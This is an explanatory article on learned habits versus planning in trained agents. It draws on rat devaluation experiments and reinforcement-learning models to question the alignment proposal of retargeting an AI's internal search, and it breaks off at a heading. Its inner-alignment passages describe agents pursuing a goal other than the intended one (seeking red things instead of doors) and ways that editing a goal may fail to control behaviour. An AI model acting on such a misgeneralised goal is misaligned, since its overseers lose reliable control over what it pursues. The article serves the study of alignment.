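# Learned habits that act without planning in trained agents

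## Habits, planning and the proposal to redirect an AI's search

A habit is a learned response that a cue or situation triggers directly, regardless of how valuable its outcome now is. Psychologists study habits in animals and people mainly by contrasting them with actions chosen for their outcomes. The same contrast applies to artificial agents, programs that learn by trial and error to play games, cross mazes or carry out tasks on a computer. Such an agent may contain both a planner, which compares possible courses of action, and responses that run without it. This matters to AI safety because some researchers hope to control an advanced system by finding its planner and giving it a new goal, which would not change the responses that bypass the planner.

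### How a trained agent picks an action

A simulated mouse is in a maze with a piece of cheese in one of the squares. At each step, the program controlling the mouse receives an image of the maze and chooses to move up, down, left or right. Its policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each move. Here the policy is a neural network, which takes the image as numbers and computes further numbers layer by layer, ending with the probabilities. The network's adjustable numbers are called weights, and the numbers it computes while processing an input are called activations. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every image.

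Nobody writes the policy by hand. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the mouse at first wanders more or less at random. Whenever it reaches the cheese the training program records a reward, and it adjusts the weights so that the moves that led there become more likely. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw, in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, sets out the usual mathematics. A task has states $s$ (for the mouse, squares of the maze), actions $a$, a reward $R(s)$ for being in a state, and probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ that an action in one state leads to another. The long-run value of an action, if the agent chooses as well as possible afterwards, is

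$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$, a number below one, makes distant rewards count for less. In words, a step is worth the reward at hand plus the discounted value of the best continuation.

An agent can learn $P$, which serves as a map, and $R$, which lists what things are worth, and work out $Q$ from them when it has to choose. One way to do this is search, or planning, which generates possible courses of action, compares their predicted results and picks one. Researchers call an agent that uses such a map model-based. A model-free agent doesn't use a map and instead stores either the values themselves or a list of which action to favour in each situation.

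Planning and habit can produce identical behavior. If the cheese always lay in the same corner during training, a mouse that searches a map and a mouse that has only learned "right at this junction, up at the next" will run the same path. For this reason, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer under this definition because it does no search.

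### The rat and the lever

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with animals and addressed it with a test called outcome devaluation. They make a reward worthless after training, then check whether the animal continues the trained action. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the common version. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, without any lever pressing, the experimenter gives it pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick, and it develops an aversion to the pellets. Control rats get the same pellets and injections on different days, so they have no reason to connect the two. Both groups then return to the lever, but pressing it no longer produces pellets.

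The test has to withhold the pellets because a rat that still received them could learn during the test that pressing leads to something nasty, and might press less for that reason alone. Without pellets, a rat that presses less than the controls must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now bad. Its pressing is goal-directed, meaning that the rat presses for the expected outcome and stops when that outcome loses its value. A rat that keeps pressing, even though it would refuse the pellet, is acting out of habit. On the classic account, Edward Thorndike's law of effect, reward has strengthened a link between the situation and the response that includes no representation of the pellet.

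Experimenters can also devalue food by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse had 45 minutes of access to the flavour of liquid food it had worked for before one lever test, and to a different flavour before a test on another day. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes a maze version of the devaluation test. After a rat has learned its turns, the experimenter makes the food at the end repulsive and watches whether the rat still runs the route. Some researchers use a stricter definition of goal-directed action. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, the action must respond both to a change in the food's value and to a change in the causal link between the action and the food.

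Habits can still be selective. Drummond and Niv (2024) point out that a person walking home by habit can turn left at the correct intersection, because the habit is tied to local cues. Similarly, a habit in the simulated mouse could be strong at one kind of junction and absent everywhere else.

### Two meanings of "without planning"

"Without planning" can describe an agent's behaviour or its internal process. In the behavioural sense, the agent's action does not depend on the current value of its outcome. In the mechanistic sense, the agent acts without internally comparing possible futures. The lever test measures the behavioural property, but people often infer the mechanistic one from the result. Daw warns against conflating the two.

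They come apart even in a simple maze. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated an agent that stores a table of predictions called the successor representation. For each square $s$, the table $M$ lists how much time the agent can expect to spend in every other square $s'$ from then on, with later visits discounted. The value of a square is then a single weighted sum:

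$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

Suppose the mouse stands at a junction, with cheese (worth 5) down the left corridor and water (worth 1) down the right. For the first square on the left, the table predicts 0.8 for the cheese and 0.1 for the water, and for the first square on the right these values are swapped. The left totals 4.1 and the right 1.3, so the mouse goes left. Now suppose the cheese makes it ill, which lowers the cheese's value to −5. The left falls to −3.9 and the right to 0.3, so the mouse turns right on its next visit. It passes the devaluation test by multiplying stored predictions by current rewards and comparing the totals, without tracing any paths at the moment of choice. Nothing in the agent generates a course of action and follows it through, although one could argue that the stored predictions are themselves a sort of summary of futures.

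Russek and colleagues put a barrier across the path an agent had learned and let the agent discover it only from the neighbouring square. The agent updated its table for that square but not for the squares further back, so when it returned to the start, it still headed for the barrier. An agent that searched a corrected map took the detour.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Searching all of a large maze takes a lot of computation, and Daw notes that an agent may search only some way ahead and use a stored value for everything beyond. For example, a mouse might search three steps ahead when the spoiled cheese is ten steps away. If its stored values date from before the cheese spoiled, the mouse will compare its options and still run to the cheese. By the devaluation test this behavior is a habit, even though a search produced it.

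Behavior can also fail the devaluation test without being habitual. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, notes that the devaluation may have been too weak, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect, or the experimenter may have devalued the wrong thing. In one widely used computer game, people kept pressing keys for pictures of fruit after the fruit had lost its value, which looked habitual. But their pressing did change when the points that the fruit earned changed in value, so they were pressing to earn points. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, likewise note that devaluation can confirm goal-directed control, but that the field has had no comparable criterion that positively detects a habit.

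Hubinger and colleagues observe that once training ends, an agent's output no longer depends on the objective used in training. If a programmer changes the cheese's reward to −5 in the code but leaves the weights alone, the mouse will keep running to the cheese even if it plans every step, because the change doesn't affect anything it observes or computes. A fair test therefore has to change the agent's observations or its internals. The proposal to retarget a search relies on editing the internals.

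### "Just retarget the search"

The proposal responds to a worry about what training by reward produces. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent in a maze earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nothing in the training mazes distinguishes the two goals. If it is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might navigate competently to the wrong place. They use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making the system's internal goal match the training objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want.

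In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a way to avoid the inner alignment problem in his post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Interpretability is the study of what a network's internals compute. Wentworth argued that, under two assumptions, engineers with good enough interpretability tools could set a system's goal directly by changing its internals.

One is that the network forms an internal concept of something people would want it to aim at, such as human values or what its user intends. Wentworth bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly the idea that the world's structure makes certain summaries natural, so very different minds arrive at the same concepts. *The Plan* (2025) illustrates this with a box of gas. Collisions soon wipe out all usable information about the individual molecules, leaving any observer, human or otherwise,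 with only the energy, the volume and the number of particles.

The other assumption is that the system develops a general-purpose search that accepts different goals. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defines this as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that performs well on that goal. A route-finding program is a simple example, since the same code finds a way between any two points on the map. He expects training to produce something similar because search works by splitting problems up. Getting from Los Angeles to Seattle, for instance, can start with finding a way to Sacramento, which is another route-finding problem. A network that can feed new goals into one search routine can reuse it for every sub-problem, and he thinks training favours such compact solutions. At least one trained network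 appears to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found internal plans in an agent that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from reward, with no planner built in. It is a stronger claim that such a search would accept any goal an engineer might insert.

Given both assumptions, engineers would find the internal concept that corresponds to the chosen target, find the search process, and then rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept. For the simulated mouse, this would mean locating the activations that represent the cheese as its planner's goal and replacing them with the ones that would represent the water. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth added that the edit should apply only to the outermost call of the search, so that the planner can still set sub-goals.

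He acknowledged that engineers would probably have to compose the target from the network's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and repeat the retargeting during training while the search is still forming. He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal, and he acknowledged that it leaves outer alignment unsolved. But he claimed that it completely solves inner alignment, since the engineers set the goal themselves. Retargeting the search is still the last step of the research programme in *The Plan*, his update of December 2025.

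### The planning route and the direct route

The two assumptions are not enough to support the claim of a complete solution, because they imply that the system contains a redirectable search but not that every action comes from it. Hubinger and colleagues write that an optimizer's behaviour looks like pursuit of its internal goal "to the degree" that the goal selects its outputs, and they describe human behaviour as a product of both inherited rules of thumb and goal-directed optimization.

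An agent's observations can affect its actions by two routes. On the planning route, the observation and a goal go into a search, and the result makes some action more likely. On the direct route, the observation makes an action more likely without using the goal. Retargeting replaces the goal, so it leaves the direct route's influence unchanged.

A simple formula makes this concrete. Suppose each action gets a score made of two parts,

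$$\text{score}(a) = S(a; o, g) + D(a; o)$$

where $o$ is the observation, $g$ the goal, $S$ the contribution of the search and $D$ that of the direct route, and suppose the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. At the junction, with cheese as the goal, the search adds 2 to "left" and a habit adds 1. The mouse goes left about 95% of the time. An engineer now changes the goal to the water on the right. The search adds its 2 to "right", the habit still adds 1 to "left", and the mouse turns right 73% of the time, against 88% if it had no habit. With a habit worth 3 it would turn right only 27% of the time, even though the engineer had found the search and retargeted it without error. Real networks need not add the two contributions so neatly. A learned cue might, for example, switch the search off altogether in some situations.

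Before the edit, both contributions point left. An observer watching the mouse in its training mazes sees it reliably get the cheese, but cannot tell how much of its success comes from search.

The old goal can also survive inside the planner. Suppose the mouse that looks three steps ahead and then relies on stored values is now set to search for water. If those values still rate squares by their distance from cheese, they will continue to guide the search. This section groups such values with the direct route, because changing the goal does not change them. Wentworth expects most of the shortcuts inside a search to be harmless because they depend on the environment and hardly on the goal, as straight-line distance is a useful guide on a road trip whatever the destination. Critics of the proposal doubt that the shortcuts in highly trained systems are so independent of the goal.

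Wentworth briefly considered habits in people. When asked in the comments whether one could retarget the search of an adult human, he granted that most people "mostly just operate out of cache", meaning that they rely on stored answers, but he still expected that a person whose search had been fixed on one target would pursue it single-mindedly. He was predicting that search would outweigh habit, which neither of his assumptions implies.

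## Theory: why training leaves habits beside a planner

Wentworth's expectation that a redirected search would dominate came out of a long exchange with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Shah called retargeting an interesting baseline but doubted that the systems people should care about would contain the search it needs. He thought that claim about how intelligence works was too specific to deserve much confidence. He also argued that search takes more computation than heuristics, the learned rules of thumb that give a decent answer without comparing many options, and that training selects strongly for efficiency.

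In a maze where each junction has two exits, ten junctions give 1,024 routes and thirty give more than a billion, but a mouse with a stored answer for each junction needs only thirty lookups. Planning methods can avoid checking every route, but Kool (2018) notes that they inevitably take more time and resources than consulting a table of stored values. In Shah's example, a model limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't consider $10^{100}$ plans. It might consider ten, or a million, and take the best, but then the quality of its choice depends mostly on how those plans were generated. If an engineer changes only how the agent ranks plans, it may still have only poor ones to choose from.

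Wentworth replied that search need not mean guess-and-check, and that heuristics are a normal part of it. The textbook case is A\*, a route-finding algorithm that always extends the partial route with the lowest score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled to reach square $n$ and $h(n)$ is a heuristic guess at the distance still to go. Shah's answer was that retargeting such a search means changing both the goal and $h$, and nobody knows how to write a new $h$ for a goal like human values. Wentworth thought the search could generate its own, for example by ignoring the maze's walls to get the straight-line distance.

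Shah and Wentworth had been picturing different systems. Shah had in mind one big search for a single fixed goal, and he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal. Wentworth was thinking of a system with a search subroutine that other parts of the system, and the search itself, constantly call with new problems. Shah asked how anyone could fix the goal of such a search without crippling it, and Wentworth replied that he would redirect only the "outermost call". Shah agreed that this design was plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but he still expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to their training domains, with search in a minor role.

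Shah also expected that an engineer with full access to an adult's brain could not easily retarget the person's search. Wentworth expected the opposite, and listed what one colleague had done at work in a couple of years, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The list is good evidence that people have a search that accepts many goals. It is weaker evidence that the search would dominate, because someone looking for housing still types, drives and talks to landlords largely by habit. Those habits cause no trouble because they suit the new goal as well as the old one, but habits that suit only the old goal could interfere with retargeting.

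### Habits outside the search and shortcuts inside it

Another commenter under the post used Stockfish, a chess program, to support the point about shortcuts. Stockfish searches through possible moves well because it has specialised ways to judge whether a position is likely to lead to a win. Suppose an engineer changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. The search procedure would still work, but judgements about winning would no longer help it decide which moves to consider. Its table of solved endgames would be useless, and someone would have to compute a new one. The commenter thought finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take an entirely separate learning process.

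A stale shortcut corrupts the planning itself, unlike a habit that bypasses the search and leaves the plan intact. For example, an A\* search might start in a corridor with cheese ten steps to the left and water ten steps to the right. An engineer has switched its goal to the water, but $h$ still measures distance to the cheese. Every square between the start and the cheese scores 10, while the squares to the right score 12, 14, 16 and so on, so the search examines the whole cheese side before it takes a step toward the water. Given enough time it will still find the water, but if it has to stop after ten squares, it will have searched only toward the cheese.

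More computation can therefore make up for a bad shortcut, because a longer search relies less on guesses. It doesn't help with a habit that bypasses the search, since the planner's answer was already correct. An engineer who reads the plan out of the network will find a poor plan in the Stockfish case, but with a habit will find a good plan and an action that contradicts it.

The Stockfish problem matters more the more competition one expects. The commenter thought that good heuristics multiply a system's speed, so a retargeted system would fall far behind specialised rivals. Another participant replied that a general system pursuing human values inefficiently might still do well enough, particularly if engineers could retarget all the relevant systems. This is a reasonable answer to the loss of efficiency, but it doesn't address bypassing habits, which can make an agent do the wrong thing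 even without competitors. A further suggestion was to read the search's target early in training and, if it was wrong, restart with different settings. That would help with both problems, since habits and shortcuts would then form around the intended goal, but it requires retraining, which retargeting was mainly meant to avoid.

### Control by the more certain system

Efficiency explains why an agent might store answers, but not when it would use them. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) gives the best-known formal answer. It models a rat with two controllers, a model-based "tree" system and a model-free "cache" system. Both estimate the long-run value $Q(s,a)$, which in this task is the probability of ending up with a reward. The tree system computes this value at the moment of choice, while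 the cache system looks up an estimate that it learned earlier by adjusting it toward the stored estimate for whatever situation came next.

Each system keeps a probability distribution over $Q$, whose variance measures the uncertainty of the estimate. For each action, the model uses the mean from the system with the lower variance. It then picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the choice favors the action with the highest value. The variance reflects ignorance about an action's value rather than randomness in its payoff, so if a lever is known to pay off exactly half the time, there is no uncertainty about its value.

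The two systems' estimates are uncertain for different reasons. The tree system uses limited experience well, because one new fact about the map immediately affects its estimates everywhere, but Daw and colleagues assume that each step of search adds some computational noise. The cache system has almost no such noise, since it only looks up stored numbers, but it learns slowly because information about a reward passes back through those numbers one situation at a time. Planning should therefore control behaviour early in training, and the cache should take over after long training for actions several steps from the reward.

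In simulations of a rat that presses a lever and then enters the food compartment, the cache came to control the lever press, while the tree kept control of entering the compartment, which is one step closer to the food. When the simulated task had two actions and two foods, the rat had less experience with each, and the tree kept control of both steps. Daw and colleagues matched these results to published rat experiments, although they concede that the evidence on distance from the reward is less persuasive than the rest. If something similar holds for artificial agents, habits should be strongest in simple, frequent situations far from the reward.

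The model also shows why retargeting would leave such habits in place. An engineer who redirects the tree system changes the rewards it plans with. The edit gives the cache system no new experience, so its stored values and its confidence in them stay the same, and it keeps control of the same actions. Rewriting the cache by hand would be a large job, because the old goal affects the stored value of every square that leads to it. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that a local change in the world usually needs only a local change in an agent's map, but it alters cached values over a wide area, and the agent must relearn all of them.

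The successor representation, the table of predicted visits from the barrier example, remains more useful when the goal changes. But it records where the agent would go under its old policy. If the trained mouse never went near the water, the table will contain little that helps it get there.

The 2005 model may not apply directly to neural networks, because nothing in an ordinary trained policy has to compute two variances and compare them. Training by reward could produce a rough equivalent, since it strengthens whichever internal route has been giving better actions in a given situation, but this is an inference from the theory that Daw and colleagues did not test.

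### Repetition without values

Some psychologists think the cache is the wrong model of habit, because it still stores an estimate of reward. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that habits store no values at all. On their account, which Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, summarise, an action becomes habitual in a situation simply because the agent has often taken it there. A simple rule of this kind is

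$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,c(a) - H(s,a)\,]$$

where $H$ is habit strength, $c(a)$ is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Reward appears nowhere in it. A separate goal-directed system does learn values, and the agent chooses by a weighted sum of these values and the habit strengths.

The habit system learns from every action the agent takes, including those the goal-directed system chose, so a deliberate action gradually becomes a habit. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated choice between two actions. Action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the probabilities swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is now better, but the habit system keeps favouring A until the agent has chosen B consistently for some time. The agent's behaviour can therefore take much longer to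 adjust than its planner does. The weight on the goal-directed system falls as habits strengthen and rises again after the swap.

There is some evidence that people work this way. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, had 70 people steer a character around a five-by-five grid, with six seconds to make four moves. The aim was to collect a number of points as close as possible to a target that changed from trial to trial. The screen always showed one default sequence of moves, which was among the best options in about 44% of trials. The researchers compared several models of the participants' choices. The best one combined reward seeking with a tendency to repeat sequences, and the tendency varied a lot between people. In the model, the probability of choosing a sequence $\pi$ is

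$$p(\pi \mid \hat{R}) \propto p(\hat{R} \mid \pi)\,p(\pi)$$

where $p(\hat{R} \mid \pi)$ measures how well the sequence serves the goal and $p(\pi)$ grows with how often the person has used it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this is the same two-part score as in the mouse example. Legler and colleagues say that they were not testing habit formation as such, and a bias that builds up within an hour may differ from a habit that takes years.

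Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people chose an option separately from how much reward it gave. Options chosen more often during training produced stronger habits at test. But these habits had little relation to the usual value-based measures, and results from different laboratory tests of habit were inconsistent with one another. The findings support repetition as one source of habit, but also make it hard to treat any single account as the theory of habits. In animals, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, report a possible biological basis for habits formed by repetition, a dopamine signal that tracks unexpected actions instead of unexpected rewards.

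The rule should also include cues. *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2021) used an equation to predict when people would brush their teeth. In this equation, habit strength grows only when the behaviour and its cue occur together, and decays otherwise. In two studies that tracked brushing for about three weeks with sensors on the toothbrushes, the computed strength predicted later brushing better than participants' reports of habit did. It also predicted brushing better than a count of past brushing, but only in the larger study.

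The difference between the two accounts matters for artificial agents because their training can resemble either one. Training by reward resembles the cache account, because an action becomes less likely once it stops being rewarded. Training a network to imitate demonstrations, as developers do when they first train a language model on text, is closer to repetition. It makes the demonstrated action more likely whether or not the action led to anything good. An agent trained both ways could have both kinds of habit.

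### A simple default under a penalty on complexity

Both accounts so far build in a separate habit system. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, asked whether one would emerge without anybody assigning it the job. They gave an agent two neural networks of the same size and with the same inputs, a control policy $\pi$ and a default policy $\pi_0$, and trained them together to maximise

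$$E_\pi[R] - \lambda\,[\,L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)\,]$$

The first term is the expected reward. $L(\pi_0)$ is the amount of information needed to describe the default policy, and $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ is the extra information needed to describe the control policy given the default. The objective therefore favours behaviour that earns a lot of reward and can be described as a simple rule plus a few exceptions. In practice, the researchers added noise to the default network's weights to limit how much detail it can hold, and trained it to copy the control network's choices. They penalised the control network for departing from the default.

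The researchers tested the agent in a grid of four rooms, where a cue told it which of two corners held the goal. The goal was in the top-left corner in 90% of training episodes and the bottom-right corner in the other 10%. After 30,000 episodes, the complete agent could reach the rarer goal from any starting point. When the researchers removed the control network, the default network always went to the top-left corner, whatever the cue. It had received the cue throughout training, but using it would have added more complexity than the benefit justified.

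The agent's habits also became harder to break with practice. In a simulated lever task, the researchers first rewarded the agent only when it pressed the lever, then rewarded it whether or not it pressed. The longer the agent had trained under the first rule, the longer it took to stop pressing. Removing the default network shortened this delay.

There is a close mathematical link to the two-part score. For a single choice with rewards $r(a)$ and a fixed default, the policy that best balances reward against departure from the default is

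$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln \pi(a) = \frac{r(a)}{\alpha} + \ln \pi_0(a) + \text{constant}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The goal and the default simply add. Moskovitz and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ for their navigation agent. In this simplified case, a reward difference of 1 adds 10 to the score of the better action, while a default that prefers the other action nine to one takes away only about 2.2. This fits with how easily their complete agent reached the rarer goal. With a heavier penalty the default would often prevail.

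In their design, the control policy always determines the action and can endorse or override the default, whereas the two systems in the 2005 model compete for control. Retargeting such an agent might go well if the engineer could change the goal that the control network uses. But the control network was itself trained under pressure to resemble the default, so some of the habit may be in its own weights. A related test suggests that the agent would also need further training to pursue new goals. It did when the researchers moved the goals to locations it had never trained on, although it found the shortest routes sooner than an agent without the complexity penalty.

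Habits can also help an agent pursue a new goal. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, built a simulated robot that uses the same network to produce habitual and goal-directed movements. An internal variable called intention has a value that doesn't depend on any goal during habitual behaviour, and a value inferred from the goal during goal-directed behaviour. The robot could use skills it had learned as habits to pursue goals without additional training. An engineer giving such an agent a new goal would want to keep most of its habits.

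Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, claims that training by reward usually gives an agent many "shards" rather than one goal. Shards are learned influences on the agent's decisions that become active in situations like those in which reward strengthened them. A mouse might have one shard that pulls it toward visible cheese and another that pulls it toward the corner where the cheese used to be, each active in only some mazes. Some shards may steer planning, so the theory isn't only about habits. If the theory is right, an engineer who finds a search process inside the agent and changes its target will have changed only one of several influences on the agent's decisions. The theory is mostly qualitative and doesn't predict how strong any given influence will be.

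### A worked example

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the mouse scores each turn at a junction as

$$\text{score}(a) = 3 \times \text{planner value}(a) + 4 \times \text{habit strength}(a)$$

and chooses with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Such scores are called logits. The planner gives 1 to the turn that leads to its target and 0 to the other turn. At familiar junctions, long training has left habit strengths of 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. At other junctions there is no habit.

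During training the target is on the left. At a familiar junction, left scores $3 + 3.6 = 6.6$, with 3 from the planner and 3.6 from the habit. Right scores 0.4, so the mouse almost always goes left. An engineer then moves the planner's target to the right. Now right scores $3 + 0.4 = 3.4$ and left scores 3.6. The habit narrowly outweighs the planner's correct answer, and the mouse turns right only 45% of the time.

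| Chance of turning toward the target | Target on the left (as in training) | Target moved to the right |
|---|---|---|
| One familiar junction | 99.8% | 45% |
| One junction with no habit | 95% | 95% |
| Ten familiar junctions in a row | 98% | 0.03% |
| Ten junctions with no habit in a row | 62% | 62% |

The left-hand column shows why training would keep the habit. It compensates for a slightly unreliable planner, raising the success rate over ten junctions from 62% to 98%. The right-hand column shows how much the same habit lowers the success rate afterwards. The mouse gets through ten familiar junctions without a mistake about three times in 10,000. Even one familiar junction among nine others cuts the chance of a perfect run from 62% to 29%.

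If the mouse could keep learning, the damage would be brief. Suppose each correct choice moves the habit strengths 10% of the way toward that choice, as in the repetition rule with $\alpha = 0.1$. After one right turn, the strengths are 0.81 and 0.19, and the chance of turning right rises to 63%. The next three right turns raise it to 76%, 85% and 91%.

This calculation leaves out the wrong turns. If habits form by repetition alone, each wrong turn strengthens the old habit a little, although with these numbers the habit still fades on average. With a habit weight of 8 instead of 4, the habit would not fade, because the mouse would turn right only 3% of the time and its left turns would keep renewing the habit.

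A frozen network gets none of this correction. Its weights no longer change, so it acts the same way on its thousandth visit to a familiar junction as on its first. A network with memory could adjust through its activations, but only in ways it learned during training.

### Could the planner override its habits?

A capable planner might notice that the agent's habits get in the way and correct for them. This is the most serious objection to the argument so far, and something like it probably lies behind Wentworth's prediction about people. In the worked example, bringing a familiar junction back up to 95% would take a planner weight of 6.2 instead of 3, so the agent would need to detect the problem and then roughly double the planner's influence in the right places.

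Mistakes are easiest to detect after they have happened. The mouse planned to go right, finds itself in the left corridor and turns back. If it can retry each junction without limit, with a 45% chance of success each time, ten familiar junctions take about 22 attempts on average, compared with 10.5 without habits. Retrying turns a near-certain failure into a delay, but only when mistakes are reversible. An agent cannot undo sending an email or deleting a file.

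To prevent the mistake, the agent has to predict its own behaviour. Ordinary planning equations don't do this. They contain the term $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step. A planner that allowed for its habits would use the value of the policy that the agent actually follows, which Carvalho and colleagues write as

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R(s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a')\Big]$$

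Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $\pi(a' \mid s')$ must include the effect of habit on the agent's next action. A planner that knew this policy could avoid states where habit is likely to cause an error, without ever suppressing a habit. In the worked example, a detour through as many as 16 unfamiliar junctions gives a better chance of an error-free run than a route through a single familiar one. But training gave the planner little opportunity to learn how habit affects its actions. While the old target was in place, habit and planner agreed, so a planner that ignored its habits made almost no errors for training to correct.

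Results from Moskovitz and colleagues' agents partly support each side. In a version of the Stroop task, where one must name the ink colour of a word that spells out a different colour, the default and control policies disagreed most when an override was needed, so their disagreement could serve as a warning signal. When the agent could choose between a version with frequent conflicts and one with few, it learned to prefer the one with few, which is a simple way of working around a habit. The researchers also trained an agent on colour naming and word reading separately, so that it never saw a conflict. When they then showed it conflicting words and colours, it answered correctly on the vast majority of trials, though the conflict still interfered. The ability to override can therefore extend to conflicts that an agent has never met.

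But that agent had learned what each task cue meant, and its design gave the control policy the final decision. A retargeted agent would have a goal inserted by an engineer, possibly in a form that never occurred in training. Its habits and its planner might also be in the same network, with no separate default policy to compare against.

Speed matters too, unless a control policy reviews every action before the agent takes it, as in Moskovitz and colleagues' design. If the two contributions add up at the output, the correction has to arrive during the same computation as the habit. If the agent must act at fixed intervals and its planner needs several rounds of computation, the habit may determine the action before the plan is ready. People have a similar problem. Nebe and colleagues cite evidence that deliberate control cannot overrule habitual responses made within about 600 milliseconds.

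Something must also trigger the override. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, point out that models in which a controller stops a habit face a regress, because one can ask what controls the controller. They favour a theory in which the amount of control depends on its expected benefit and cost. In a trained network, the trigger would itself be learned, and it might be missing in the situations where the habit had always been right.

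Intelligence and knowledge of a new goal are not always enough to override a habit. Zhang and colleagues recall a press conference early in the COVID-19 pandemic at which Mark Rutte, then prime minister of the Netherlands, told the public to stop shaking hands. He then welcomed a medical expert onto the stage and shook his hand. A person can learn from such a slip and keep their hands in their pockets next time. An agent with frozen weights could do the same only if it remembered the slip and had been trained to use such memories.

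## Animal experiments: worthless rewards and silenced brain regions

Experimenters can make a reward worthless to a rat or mouse, switch off part of its brain, and watch whether the animal still works for the reward. These experiments give the best evidence that an animal can know what an action leads to even when that knowledge doesn't control the action. They also show that a different room or an unexpected treat can end a habit, so habits are less permanent than many people assume.

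### Short and long training

The devaluation test dates from 1981, when Adams and Dickinson reported two experiments with hungry rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that rats that had fallen ill after eating their sucrose pellets pressed the lever less than the controls did. The law of effect couldn't explain this, because a later illness unrelated to pressing should not change a link between the box and the press.

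*Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early experiment by Adams in which the effect of devaluation depended on how long the rats had trained. Rats that had only just learned the task pressed less after the reward was devalued, but rats that had kept training long after mastering it kept pressing.

The amount of training needed to form a habit depends on the task. When the lever is always available, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough, according to Bouton. But when his laboratory rewarded pressing only during a 30-second tone, rats still adjusted to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. These rats had earned a pellet in only about half of the tones. Other rats, which earned at least one pellet in every tone but had the same total number of rewarded presses, did form a habit. Bouton proposes that animals stop paying attention to what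 they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. His explanation doesn't cover every cue, because when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed a habit whether or not every trial ended in food.

Dickinson had proposed that habits form when an animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. The connection is strong on a ratio schedule, which delivers food after a certain number of presses, so an animal that presses twice as fast gets twice as much. It is weak on an interval schedule, where food becomes available after a delay and the next press collects it, so pressing faster brings little extra. Interval schedules do tend to produce habits sooner, but Bouton points out that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether the weak connection creates the habit after long practice.

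The type of food also affects habit formation. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, six rats worked for sugar solution and seven for grain pellets on the same task. Both groups adjusted to devaluation after one session. With more training, the sugar group soon stopped adjusting, but the pellet group did not. These groups are small, but together with the tone experiments they show that we can't tell from the number of training trials alone whether a behavior is a habit.

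### Has the animal learned the new value?

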